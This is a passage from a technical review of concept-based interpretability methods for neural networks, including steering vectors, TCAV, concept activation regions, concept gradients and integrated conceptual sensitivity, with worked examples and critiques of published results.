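For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, giving a cosine below 0.25, or an angle of more than 75 degrees. So even when steering worked well, the difference between a typical pair of answers pointed well away from the steering vector.

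Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation is too complex for a single vector. This fits the results, but the differences can also point in different directions because each pair contains details unrelated to the behaviour, or because the questions mix several behaviours under one name. The answer format may also cause some of the unreliability. Braun cites earlier work that attributed part of it to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

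High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering. In a further experiment, Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. When the prompts contained instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and left the answer blank, the differences agreed so well that a vector built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most cases. But the resulting vectors steered no better than the others, probably because the repeated instructions add the same shift to every difference, whether or not that shift has much to do with the behaviour. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but less so for choosing between kinds of prompt.

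For the least steerable behaviours, the two sets overlapped along the line through their means, but other linear classifiers separated them completely. This adds little evidence that a separable concept can lack a constant direction, because Braun tested the classifiers on the 1,000 activations used to train them, and perfect training accuracy is easy to reach with so few points in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment on lists of numbers is better evidence because Sarfati and colleagues measured accuracy on new activations.

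### Direction and position in the picture

In an image network, a concept's direction can depend on where the concept appears. In the flattened activations of a convolutional layer, each position in the grid has its own entries, so stripes on the left of an image mainly change different entries from stripes on the right. The two shifts can be almost perpendicular even though the layer applies the same weights at every position.

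Nicolson and colleagues showed this by reshaping a CAV into the grid and computing the length of the vector at each position. When the concept appeared only on one side of the example pictures, the lengths were large on that side and close to zero in much of the rest of the grid. When the concept could appear anywhere, the lengths were even after averaging over 30 CAVs, each fitted with a different random set. Single CAVs were still uneven, in patterns that changed with the random set, so a user who fits only one may get a vector that weights some positions more heavily by chance.

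They then trained a network on Elements pictures with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the general CAVs for stripes and triangles had high scores, and so did CAVs fitted to examples with the concept on the left. CAVs fitted to examples with the concept on the right often had scores no different from those of random CAVs. A user who computed only the general score would conclude that stripes favour the class and miss that they do so only on the left.

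Position also mattered in networks that were not trained on classes of this kind. For the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of the example pictures. For some classes, including "anemone fish", the two versions of a concept had scores on opposite sides of neutral. Transformers may be less affected. When Nicolson and colleagues trained the image transformer ViT-B/16 on the Elements pictures, its scores still depended on position, but much less than a ResNet50's.

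### From one layer to the next

Let *F* be the part of the network between two layers, and let *v* and *w* be a concept's vectors in the earlier and the later layer. Adding *v* in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding *w* in the later one only if

*F*(*a* + *v*) = *F*(*a*) + *w* for every activation *a*

A single ReLU unit, which sets negative values to zero, already breaks this condition. With *v* = 1, the change in its output depends on the starting value:

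| *a* | Output before | Output after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No single *w* equals 0, 0.5 and 1.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition holds only if *F* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of *v*. This follows because, for any matrix *M* such that *Mv* = *w*, *F*(*a*) − *Ma* has the same value at *a* and at *a* + *v*. They consider it unlikely that a network would contain a repeating pattern whose period happens to be a CAV. The realistic exception is a network that is linear along *v*, where the repeating part is constant along *v*.

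For a small step ε, the general rule is

*F*(*a* + ε*v*) ≈ *F*(*a*) + ε*J*(*a*)*v*

where *J*(*a*), the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes of *F* at *a*. The network carries *v* forward to *J*(*a*)*v*, which depends on the input. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian stays the same as long as the same units are switched on, so all the inputs in such a region share one carried vector. Many networks also add a layer's input to its output, which passes part of *v* on unchanged. Braun suggests that these connections help directions keep their meaning from layer to layer.

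The chain rule shows what this means for TCAV. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ compute the same logit from the earlier and the later layer, then

∇*h*₁(*a*) · *v* = ∇*h*₂(*F*(*a*)) · *J*(*a*)*v*

The sensitivities in the two layers would agree exactly if the later CAV were *J*(*a*)*v*. But TCAV uses one vector for all inputs.

For example, suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the inputs of two ReLUs, whose outputs are *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the logit is *b*₁ − 2*b*₂. The first input is always well above zero. The second is well above zero in 40% of pictures and far below zero in the other 60%. Before the ReLUs, the CAV is (1, 1), and the sensitivity is −1 for the 40% and 1 for the rest, so the score is 0.6. After the ReLUs, the concept adds (1, 1) to the 40% and (1, 0) to the rest. The CAV, taken as the difference of means, is now (1, 0.4). The sensitivity is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for every picture, so the score is 1.

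Only the score of 0.6 is correct, because the concept lowers the logit for 40% of the pictures. The later layer cannot give this score because only a weighted sum follows it, so the logit's gradient is the same for every input and any single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their Elements and ImageNet experiments for this reason.

### How often layers disagree

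To test consistency in trained networks, Nicolson and colleagues moved activations along a CAV by about 1% of their average length and passed them to a later layer. They compared the result with a similar step along that layer's own CAV. For stripes in ResNet50, the two results differed, but less than they did when the later vector came from random pictures. Adjusting the later vector to minimize the difference reduced it but did not eliminate it, so better examples alone would not make the two layers consistent.

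Such differences matter to a TCAV user only if they change the scores. Nicolson and colleagues checked, for each concept and class, whether the scores in different layers fell on the same side of the neutral value. Their agreement measure is 1 when all layers fall on the same side and 0 when they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5, and choosing each layer's side by coin toss would give 0.27 on average.

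| | Elements network | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with evenly split layers | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Layers usually agree on the sign of a concept's influence, but a user who tests only one layer has a substantial chance of getting a result that conflicts with those from other layers. In the Elements network, the shape "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In ResNet50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested, while results from earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes. The classifiers for stripes were more than 96%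 accurate in all of these layers, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one layer's result.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the vectors in different layers represent different parts of a concept. The images they generated to match the "car" vector showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. Conflicting scores from two layers may therefore both be correct, one for boxes and one for car parts, but neither would justify a general statement about how cars affect the class.

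Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, which can reveal when a result depends on the choice of layer. Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the CAVs in all layers are computed from the same pictures, and any faults in those pictures affect them all. In the melanoma network, many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers, even though Nicolson and colleagues didn't trust the vectors for those concepts.

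## Replacing the single vector with regions and local gradients

No fixed vector represents the concept "both halves match", but a curved boundary can separate the two matching activations from the other two. The matching activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie in opposite corners. One approach is to replace the CAV with a region of activation space, and another is to compute a new concept direction for every input.

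### Concept activation regions

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that training does not push a network to make concepts linearly separable. Their example is a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its final layer needs a flat boundary between any two classes, but the striped classes, tigers and zebras, could still lie in opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows in the other two, so that no flat boundary separates striped animals from unstriped ones.

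"Concept Activation Regions" replaces linear separability with a weaker assumption called smoothness. It assumes that activation space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and that nearby activations in a well-populated part of the space belong to the same region. The concept can then occupy several separate clusters.

Closeness is measured by a kernel, a function of two activations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

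κ(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−γ²‖*a* − *a*′‖²)

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, faster for larger γ. The concept density at an activation *a* is

ρ(*a*) = average of κ(*a*, *p*) over concept examples *p* − average of κ(*a*, *n*) over the other examples *n*

For the four activations in the matching example, ρ is a product of two factors, one with the sign of *a*₁ and the other with the sign of *a*₂. It is therefore positive exactly where *a*₁ · *a*₂ is positive, which is the correct region.

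Computing ρ means comparing each new activation with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region's boundary with a support vector machine that uses the same kernel but keeps only some of the examples. The importance of a concept to a class is then a simple count:

TCAR score = (number of the class's inputs whose activations lie in the region) / (number of inputs in the class)

They tested the method on three networks. One recognises handwritten digits, with concepts such as loops and curvature. Another classifies heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with four kinds of abnormal beat as concepts. The third is the image network Inception v3, trained on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes as concepts. For each concept, they used 200 examples that contained it and 200 that did not. On new examples, the regions detected concepts substantially more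 accurately than linear CAVs, especially in later layers. In the penultimate layer of the bird network, the regions' average accuracy was 93%.

They then compared the scores with the true share of each class's inputs that show the concept, according to human labels.

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with the true share | Correlation of TCAV with the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
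| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

### Membership in a region is not use

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. But accurate concept classifiers produce the high correlations almost automatically. If a concept's classifier makes no mistakes, the TCAR score equals the share of the class's inputs that show the concept, whatever the later layers do, because the formula doesn't include those layers.

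In the earlier three-unit network, the logit does not depend on *a*₃, the unit that carries the concept, but the TCAR score is still 1 if every picture in the class shows the concept. TCAR therefore measures how often a decodable concept occurs in a class. TCAV is meant to measure something else, so its weaker correlation with that frequency is not evidence against it.

A medical example has the same problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors sort these cancers into five grades, and classifiers for the grades were 90 to 100% accurate when given the activations of the network's penultimate layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had discovered the grades by itself. However, the grades are calculated from two Gleason scores, which are both inputs to the network, so a layer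 that merely preserved these inputs could also allow high accuracy. Repeating the test on an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the accuracy comes from training.

If a region's kernel depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the whole activation space leaves every TCAR score unchanged. But rescaling a single unit changes the distances, so regions, like filter directions, can differ between networks that always give the same output.

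### Local directions from a region

An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* treats the gradient of the density, ∇ρ(*a*), as a local concept vector. It reintroduces the downstream network *h* by defining the sensitivity as ∇ρ(*a*) · ∇*h*(*a*). With the linear kernel κ(*a*, *a*′) = *a* · *a*′, the density is the dot product of *a* and the difference between the two sets' means, so its gradient is the pattern direction for every input.

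With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient points towards nearby concept examples and away from nearby examples without the concept. In the matching example, this gives the right direction at all four activations. But density measures closeness to the examples, so it can fall as the concept becomes stronger than it is in any of them. At (2, 2), the product *a*₁ · *a*₂ is 4, yet for γ = 1 the density gradient points back towards (1, 1). If the logit is also *a*₁ · *a*₂, the sensitivity is about −0.54, although it should be positive.

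The gradient also becomes tiny far from the examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar had this problem when they used the density to find which pixels indicate a concept. With only the support vectors in the sum, the pixel scores often vanished, so they went back to using all the examples.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) fits a single vector to the boundary between two concepts. The method finds pairs of activations that mark the boundary, one from each concept, and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the differences within pairs. In a small digit network with the ten digits as concepts, these vectors raised the target digit's logit more than ordinary CAVs did in almost every case. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the unit vector that raises a logit fastest on average points along that logit's average gradient, whatever the concept is. The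 method also assumes one direction is enough. In the matching example, the differences across the boundary are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero.

### Concept gradients

In *Concept Gradients*, Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023) train a model *g* that predicts from an activation how strongly the concept is present. This model can be a neural network, so its gradient ∇*g* can point in a different direction at every activation. They then measure how fast the logit changes as the concept's strength changes.

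With a single unit, the logit changes with respect to the concept at the rate *h*′/*g*′. This follows from the chain rule, because a small change in the unit changes the logit at the rate *h*′ and the concept at the rate *g*′.

With many units, we first have to choose how the activation moves. A small step Δ changes the concept by ∇*g* · Δ and the logit by ∇*h* · Δ. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest step that changes the concept at a rate of 1, which is Δ = ∇*g*/‖∇*g*‖². The logit then changes at the rate

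Concept gradient = (∇*g* · ∇*h*) / ‖∇*g*‖²

If the logit depends on the activation only through the concept, so that *h*(*a*) = *p*(*g*(*a*)) for some function *p*, then ∇*h* = *p*′∇*g* and the formula gives exactly *p*′.

An ordinary CAV is the special case in which *g* is linear. If *g*(*a*) = *v* · *a* + *b*, then ∇*g* = *v* everywhere, and the concept gradient is (*v* · ∇*h*)/‖*v*‖². This is the usual conceptual sensitivity, computed with *v* scaled to unit length, divided by the original length of *v*. The sign is the same, so counting the positive values gives the same TCAV score.

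Regions and local gradients help when the concept's direction changes across activation space. For example, if the concept and the logit both equal *a*₁ · *a*₂, strengthening the concept always raises the logit by the same amount.

| Activation | ∇*g* = ∇*h* | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Concept gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
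| (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The fixed vector (1, 0) gives a TCAV score of 0.5, which suggests that the concept has no consistent effect. The concept gradient is 1 everywhere except at (0, 0), where ∇*g* is zero and the formula is undefined.

### The choice of step

Steps that change the concept by the same amount can have very different effects on the logit. Bai and colleagues give the example of a layer with one unit for colour and one for shape, where the concept is colour and the logit is colour minus shape. A step that changes only colour by 1 raises the logit by 1. A step that also changes shape by α has the same effect on the concept but changes the logit by 1 − α. Bai and colleagues argue for the shortest step because it leaves everything perpendicular to the concept unchanged.

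This works if the model *g* responds only to colour, but a trained classifier may also use other units to cancel noise. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, stripes shift the activation by (1, 0), the best linear classifier has weights (1, −0.8), and the logit's gradient is (1, 2). Two possible steps have these effects:

| Step | Change in *g* | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the real effect of stripes | 1 | 1 |
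| (0.61, −0.49), the shortest step | 1 | −0.37 |

The concept gradient is −0.37, so it has the wrong sign. A nonlinear *g* can follow a curve, but its gradient at each point is still a filter rather than a pattern.

The shortest step also depends on the scale of the units. Bai and colleagues show that dividing by ‖∇*g*‖² corrects for scale when each concept uses one unit of its own, but this correction does not work in general. In the earlier network where the concept shifts two units equally, making the first unit ten times larger changes the concept gradient from 0.25 to −0.49 without affecting any prediction.

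A concept's gradient can depend on which other concepts are held fixed. Suppose the logit is *x*₀ + *x*₁ and the concepts are *c*₀ = *x*₀ and *c*₁ = *x*₀ + 0.1*x*₁. Their concept gradients are 1 and 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly. The first joint gradient is negative because raising *c*₀ while *c*₁ stays fixed requires lowering *x*₁ by ten times as much. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different changes. Bai and colleagues recommend separate gradients because these agreed better with human labels.

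### How concept gradients performed

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in the preprint *Concept Gradient*, tested the method on a network with a known answer. They defined two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65, two concepts and a target:

*c*₀ = sin(0.5388·*x*₀), *c*₁ = sin(0.9198·*x*₁), *y* = 0.3633·*c*₀ + 0.2271·*c*₁

In one experiment, a network was trained to predict *y* from the inputs. The correct sensitivities are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer.

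The large gap between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because CAVs do worse than a constant answer. Always answering 0.295 for both concepts would give an error of about 0.0046, averaged over the two. CAVs do worse at least partly because they are scaled to length 1, so their sensitivities are not in units of the concept. The experiment also barely tests the problem of changing directions. Each sine rises over the whole range of its input, so in the input space only the steepness of the concepts changes.

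The main benchmark used the 112 bird attributes in CUB. To obtain *g*, Bai and colleagues took a copy of the species classifier and trained its later layers to predict the attributes. They then ranked the attributes by importance and measured recall@30, which reflects how many of the attributes that people had assigned to the bird were among the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.3. The published version reports these results for single pictures and for whole species:

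| Network | CAV, pictures | Concept gradient, pictures | TCAV, species | Concept gradient, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The average gain is 7.9 percentage points for pictures and 21.7 for species. The preprint instead reports increases of 6% in the best recall@30 and 30% in the average over layers, but its own table shows a larger gap, for example 0.98 against 0.73 in Inception v3.

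Recall of human labels measures agreement with people about what the birds look like. A network may recognise gulls by the sea behind them. A faithful explanation of that network would rank the gull's labelled attributes low and score badly on the benchmark, while an unfaithful one listing typical features of gulls would score well. Even a network that looks only at the birds may need just a few of the 30 to 40 attributes that apply to each bird. The benchmark is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network uses the labelled attributes.

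Bai and colleagues' medical example relies on the same kind of agreement. They explained a network that predicts death after a heart attack and compared the importance of several complications with the medical literature. Concept gradients agreed better with the literature on chronic heart failure, which is often fatal. It scored 3.27 with concept gradients and −1.26 with CAVs. But CAVs did better on rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal. Among the six complications in the main table, it ranked first with CAVs and third with concept gradients. Neither comparison shows what the network learned from its 1,700 patients.

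### A flexible model can supply the concept itself

The main objection to both methods is that a sufficiently flexible model can compute a concept that the network itself does not compute. Suppose the logit is *a*₁, so the network uses only the left half of the picture. A flexible model can still learn without error whether the halves match, as *g* = *a*₁ · *a*₂. If 90% of the class's pictures have activation (1, 1) and the rest have (1, −1), the concept gradient is 0.5 for the first group and −0.5 for the second. The share of positive gradients is 0.9, and so is the TCAR score. Both suggest that matching halves favour the class.

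The bird benchmark could have the same flaw. In the preprint, all pictures of a species have the same attribute labels, so a copy of the species classifier could learn "white breast" by adding up the logits of all the white-breasted species, without detecting a breast in any picture. The gradient of this sum includes each of those logits' gradients. If these are roughly perpendicular, "white breast" will have a positive concept gradient for exactly the right species. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce a recall close to the 0.98 in the preprint.

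In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) give the concept model the same structure as the downstream network and start training from the same weights. They argue that if the network uses a concept, its structure must be able to extract it. So if a model with that structure cannot learn the concept, the concept cannot have influenced the prediction, even if a more powerful model could detect it.

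This restriction solves the problem with the left half of the picture. The downstream network there is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum cannot detect whether the halves match, so the concept model would be inaccurate and the user would discard the concept.

Their argument is stronger for ruling out concepts than for showing that the network uses them. If a model with the same structure as the downstream network fails to learn a concept, that is evidence that the network doesn't use it, provided there were enough examples and training went well. If the model succeeds, that shows only that the structure could compute the concept with suitable weights, and the network's actual weights may compute something else. In an early layer, the downstream network is nearly the whole network, so a model with the same structure could learn almost any visible concept, whether or not the network uses it.

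Bai and colleagues also start the concept model from the network's own weights. When they computed concept gradients for the input pixels, recall@30 was 0.87 to 0.95 if the concept model had the same design as the network and 0.49 to 0.62 if it didn't. Starting an Inception v3 concept model from general-purpose weights instead of the species classifier's weights lowered recall from 0.87 to 0.58, although the concept model was still 92% accurate. Explanations of one network can therefore depend heavily on the choice of concept model, and accuracy doesn't show which concept model to trust.

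Making the concept model more flexible did little harm in later layers. When Bai and colleagues repeated one block of a ResNet50 concept model up to four times, accuracy stayed at 79% and recall for species rose from 0.81 to 0.82.

With a flexible *g*, the concept gradient can also miss a real influence. If two units carry the same information about a concept, the network may use one while *g* uses the other. The gradients of the network and *g* are then perpendicular, so the concept gradient is zero even though the network relies on the concept. Bai and colleagues expect this in early layers, which contain more redundant information. They recommend using the latest layer from which *g* can still predict the concept well.

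### The cost in examples and stability

A curved boundary usually needs more examples than a flat one. In the digit network, concept regions grew more accurate up to about 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. Bai and colleagues trained their concept models on labelled pictures from CUB, which contains about 11,000, and warn that a nonlinear model can overfit when data are scarce. A TCAV user with thirty pictures of stripes has too few for either method. Training a separate network for a concept also takes much more computation than subtracting two means.

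Errors in the concept examples affect both methods, as they do CAVs. Concept gradients have another source of error because they vary between training runs. Bai and colleagues trained their Inception v3 concept models with five random seeds and found that ∇*g* varied more when they retrained from earlier layers. Linear CAVs also recovered the labelled attributes less well in those layers, which is where a nonlinear model could improve on them most.

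As with linear CAVs, accuracy on new pictures does not guarantee a stable direction. Where the concept model is nearly flat, dividing by ‖∇*g*‖² turns a small error in the gradient into a large error in the result. Averaging the concept gradient over eight slightly perturbed copies of each input made little difference in Bai and colleagues' tests. Refitting *g* with new seeds and new halves of the concept set would show for which inputs the sign can be trusted.

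## What the derivative score leaves out

More examples, pattern directions and local gradients can all make the estimate of a concept's direction more accurate. But even with the exact direction for every input, the TCAV score can misstate how much the network relies on the concept, because it records only the sign of the slope at one point for each input.

### Small and large effects get the same score

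A TCAV score doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the output. If, in every zebra picture, stripes raise the zebra logit at a rate of 5 and grass raises it at a rate of 0.001, both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain that TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities because their scale is unknown. A sensitivity of 0.3 may be large in one network and negligible in another.

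In the last layer of the image network EfficientNet-B3, the concepts ball, hoop, floor and jersey all scored 1 for the class "basketball", while perceived race scored 0.91 and perceived gender 0.85. A reader can't tell from these scores whether the ball matters more than the floor, or whether race matters nearly as much as either.

Schnoor and colleagues soften the count in α-TCAV. Instead of counting each input as 0 or 1, they average

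Φ(α*S*(*x*))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value rises around zero. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0, 0.5 and 2 count as 0.5, 0.69 and 0.98. A zero sensitivity therefore no longer looks like a negative influence. As α grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV.

They derive two values of α from a Gaussian model of the sampling error. One reproduces the average score of many CAVs using a single CAV, without increasing the variance. The other turns each input's contribution into the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. This probability measures confidence in the sign, not the size of the effect. With enough examples, a sensitivity of 0.001 would count as nearly 1 because it would almost certainly be positive.

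### A linear downstream network allows only 0 or 1

If only a weighted sum with weights *w* follows the chosen layer, every input has the same sensitivity, *w* · *v*, so a single CAV scores 0 or 1, as in the earlier example with two ReLUs. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any concept vector, including random ones. With *w* = (1, 2), the arbitrary vector (−0.6, 0.8) gives every input a sensitivity of 1, so it scores 1, and its opposite scores 0.

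Averaging over many CAVs gives a number between 0 and 1, but a mean score of 0.9 in such a layer means that 90% of the fitted vectors had a positive product with *w*. It doesn't measure how the concept's effect varies between pictures.

Aslam and colleagues point out that the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks usually has this problem, because only a fully connected layer separates it from the logits. Averaging is also linear, so the grid of activations that enters the pooling layer has the same problem. A user who picks the last convolutional block may not expect this.

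E-TCAV uses the theorem as a shortcut. It replaces the gradients for all inputs with one dot product in the penultimate layer, and uses the result in place of the scores of the last few layers. With pattern CAVs, the average absolute difference in score between layers was mostly below 0.25 for up to four layers before the penultimate one. In the example with two ReLUs, the shortcut would hide the 40% of pictures in which the concept lowers the logit.

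### Saturation, and the difference between more and some

A derivative describes the network only near the current activation. Suppose *a*₁ measures the strength of stripes and contributes min(*a*₁, 1) to the logit, so increasing it beyond 1 has no effect. A ReLU network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*₁). If every picture in the class has *a*₁ = 3, every sensitivity is 0 and so is the TCAV score, even though setting *a*₁ to 0 would lower the logit by 1.

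α-TCAV would give 0.5 here, which is neutral instead of negative but still misses the network's reliance on stripes. A slightly wrong CAV makes matters worse, because the error then decides the sign. If the logit also includes 0.5·*a*₂, the CAV (0.995, 0.1) gives a sensitivity of 0.05 and a score of 1, while (0.995, −0.1) gives a score of 0.

Even without saturation, adding more of a concept can have a different effect from having it at all. The table shows both effects for three logits.

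| Logit | *a*₁ in every picture | Sensitivity | TCAV score | Logit minus its value at *a*₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*a*₁, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a*₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4*a*₁ − *a*₁² | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

In the second row, the concept is absent from every picture and so cannot have contributed to any prediction, yet it gets the highest possible score. In the third row, the concept's presence raises the logit by 3, although adding more of it would lower the logit. The derivative shows what would strengthen a prediction, but explaining why the network made that prediction requires the last column.

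### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a prediction among input features, usually pixels. It starts from a baseline that stands for missing information, such as a black picture, and averages the slopes on the way from the baseline to the actual input. Schrouff and colleagues apply it to activations. If the baseline has activation *a*′ and the input has activation *a*, the path is the straight line

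*a*(*t*) = *a*′ + *t*(*a* − *a*′), with *t* running from 0 to 1

The contribution of unit *i* is

(*aᵢ* − *a*′*ᵢ*) × average slope of *h* with respect to unit *i* along the path

By the chain rule, the contributions of all units add up to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′), a property called completeness. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 1/3. The unit changes by 3, so its contribution is 1/3 × 3 = 1, as it should be.

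To get a score for a concept, Schrouff and colleagues replace the unit by the CAV. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity, or ICS, is

ICS(*x*) = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × average of ∇*h*(*a*(*t*)) · *v* along the path

This is the local score, for one input. The global score is the mean of the local scores over the class's inputs, so it keeps the magnitudes that TCAV discards. In this version, *h* is the predicted probability instead of the logit, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to 40 percentage points.

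The formula contains *v* twice, so for a fixed baseline, reversing the CAV doesn't change the ICS. Suppose each unit of "dotted" lowers the zebra logit by 1, and a zebra picture has 2 units less of it than the baseline. With *h* as the logit, the ICS is (−2) × (−1) = 2. The positive score is correct because the absence of dots favours "zebra", but a reader could easily think it means that dots favour "zebra".

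### Two synthetic tests

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on networks whose training data determined which concepts they should use. One dataset, BARS, contains noisy pictures of bars that are red or green and horizontal or vertical. They trained one small network to recognise orientation and another to recognise colour. In the orientation network, CAV classifiers could identify a bar's colour perfectly in all three layers, but changing the colour altered the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average. Colour still had significant TCAV scores in two of the layers, while its ICS was close to zero.

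They also computed a contrast: the concept's score in the network that needs it, minus its highest score for any class in the network that doesn't. The ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, from a score of 1 in the first network and a neutral 0.5 in the second. For ICS, a larger contrast is better. These are the medians over resampled CAVs, with 95% intervals and a black picture as the ICS baseline:

| Concept | Layer | TCAV contrast | ICS contrast |
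|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1 | 0 (0 to 1) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation | 2 | 0 (0 to 1) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation | 3 | 1 (0 to 1) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour | 1 | 0.93 (0 to 1) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour | 2 | 0 (0 to 0) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
| Colour | 3 | 1 (0 to 1) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

The second dataset, BAM, consists of objects such as dogs and backpacks pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms, in balanced combinations. One network learned to classify the objects and another the scenes. In the last layer of ResNet50, TCAV's median contrasts for six concepts were again near 0 or 1, while ICS's were between 0.73 and 0.92.

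The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV because Schrouff and colleagues computed the contrast for each CAV separately, and a single CAV's score tends towards 0 or 1 in late layers. TCAV users average over many CAVs, and averaging scores that flip between 0 and 1 would bring an irrelevant concept's score closer to 0.5. The significant scores for colour are stronger evidence against sign counting, since the significance test should have removed them. ICS also did much worse in earlier layers, and in one of them its contrast for "dog" was 0.00, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.23.

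Sampling error in the CAV may explain part of this weakness. For the last layer of a two-class network, with the nearest activation that gives a 50% prediction as the baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = (cosine between *v* and *w*)² × (predicted probability − 0.5)

Suppose the concept's true direction is *w* and the predicted probability is 0.95. The exact CAV gives an ICS of 0.45, but a CAV whose cosine with *w* is 0.65 gives 0.19. The TCAV score is 1 in both cases. A low ICS can therefore mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the CAV is poor. Schrouff and colleagues sometimes got ICS values below 0.1% when they had few concept pictures and a large network. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures helped in most layers.

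On ordinary photographs, ICS gave different scores to concepts that sign counting had scored similarly. For "basketball", the ball had the largest score, followed by the hoop, then the floor and jersey. The scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with global scores and 82% with both global and local scores. The rise to 82% is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a local score depends on the prediction itself. If a picture's local scores are all near zero, a participant can guess "not zebra" without learning how the network uses any concept.

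### The choice of baseline and path

ICS measures a concept's contribution relative to a baseline, and there is no neutral choice. The BARS orientation network gives a black picture a 62% probability of being vertical and a white picture 100%. Relative to the white picture, a confident prediction of "vertical" leaves nothing to explain. In the last layer of the BAM networks, the choice changed the contrast by a factor of up to about 30:

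| Concept | CAV direction reduced | Black picture | 50% or equally uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The baseline in the first column of results is *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*, which moves the activation against the CAV. The whole path then runs along *v*, and for a CAV of length 1 the formula reduces to

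ICS = *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a* − λ*v*)

This measure is the change in output when the user removes some of the concept, so it needs no integral, but it does need a value for λ. If λ is very small, every concept seems unimportant, and if it is very large, almost every direction seems important. Schrouff and colleagues used λ = 100 for these results and left the tuning to future work.

The straight path from the baseline to the activation is also a choice, and it affects how much credit each direction gets. Suppose the logit is *a*₁ · *a*₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the activation is (1, 1). The straight path credits each unit with 0.5, while a path that raises *a*₁ and then *a*₂ credits *a*₂ with the whole change. Both satisfy completeness, since the credits sum to the change in the logit, but how that change is divided between directions can depend on activations that no input produces.

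Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that even the baseline may not match any real input. They also found pictures that looked identical to the originals and got the same prediction from the network, but whose activations were on the opposite side of the CAV's boundary. So a step along the CAV does not necessarily correspond to a visible change in the concept.

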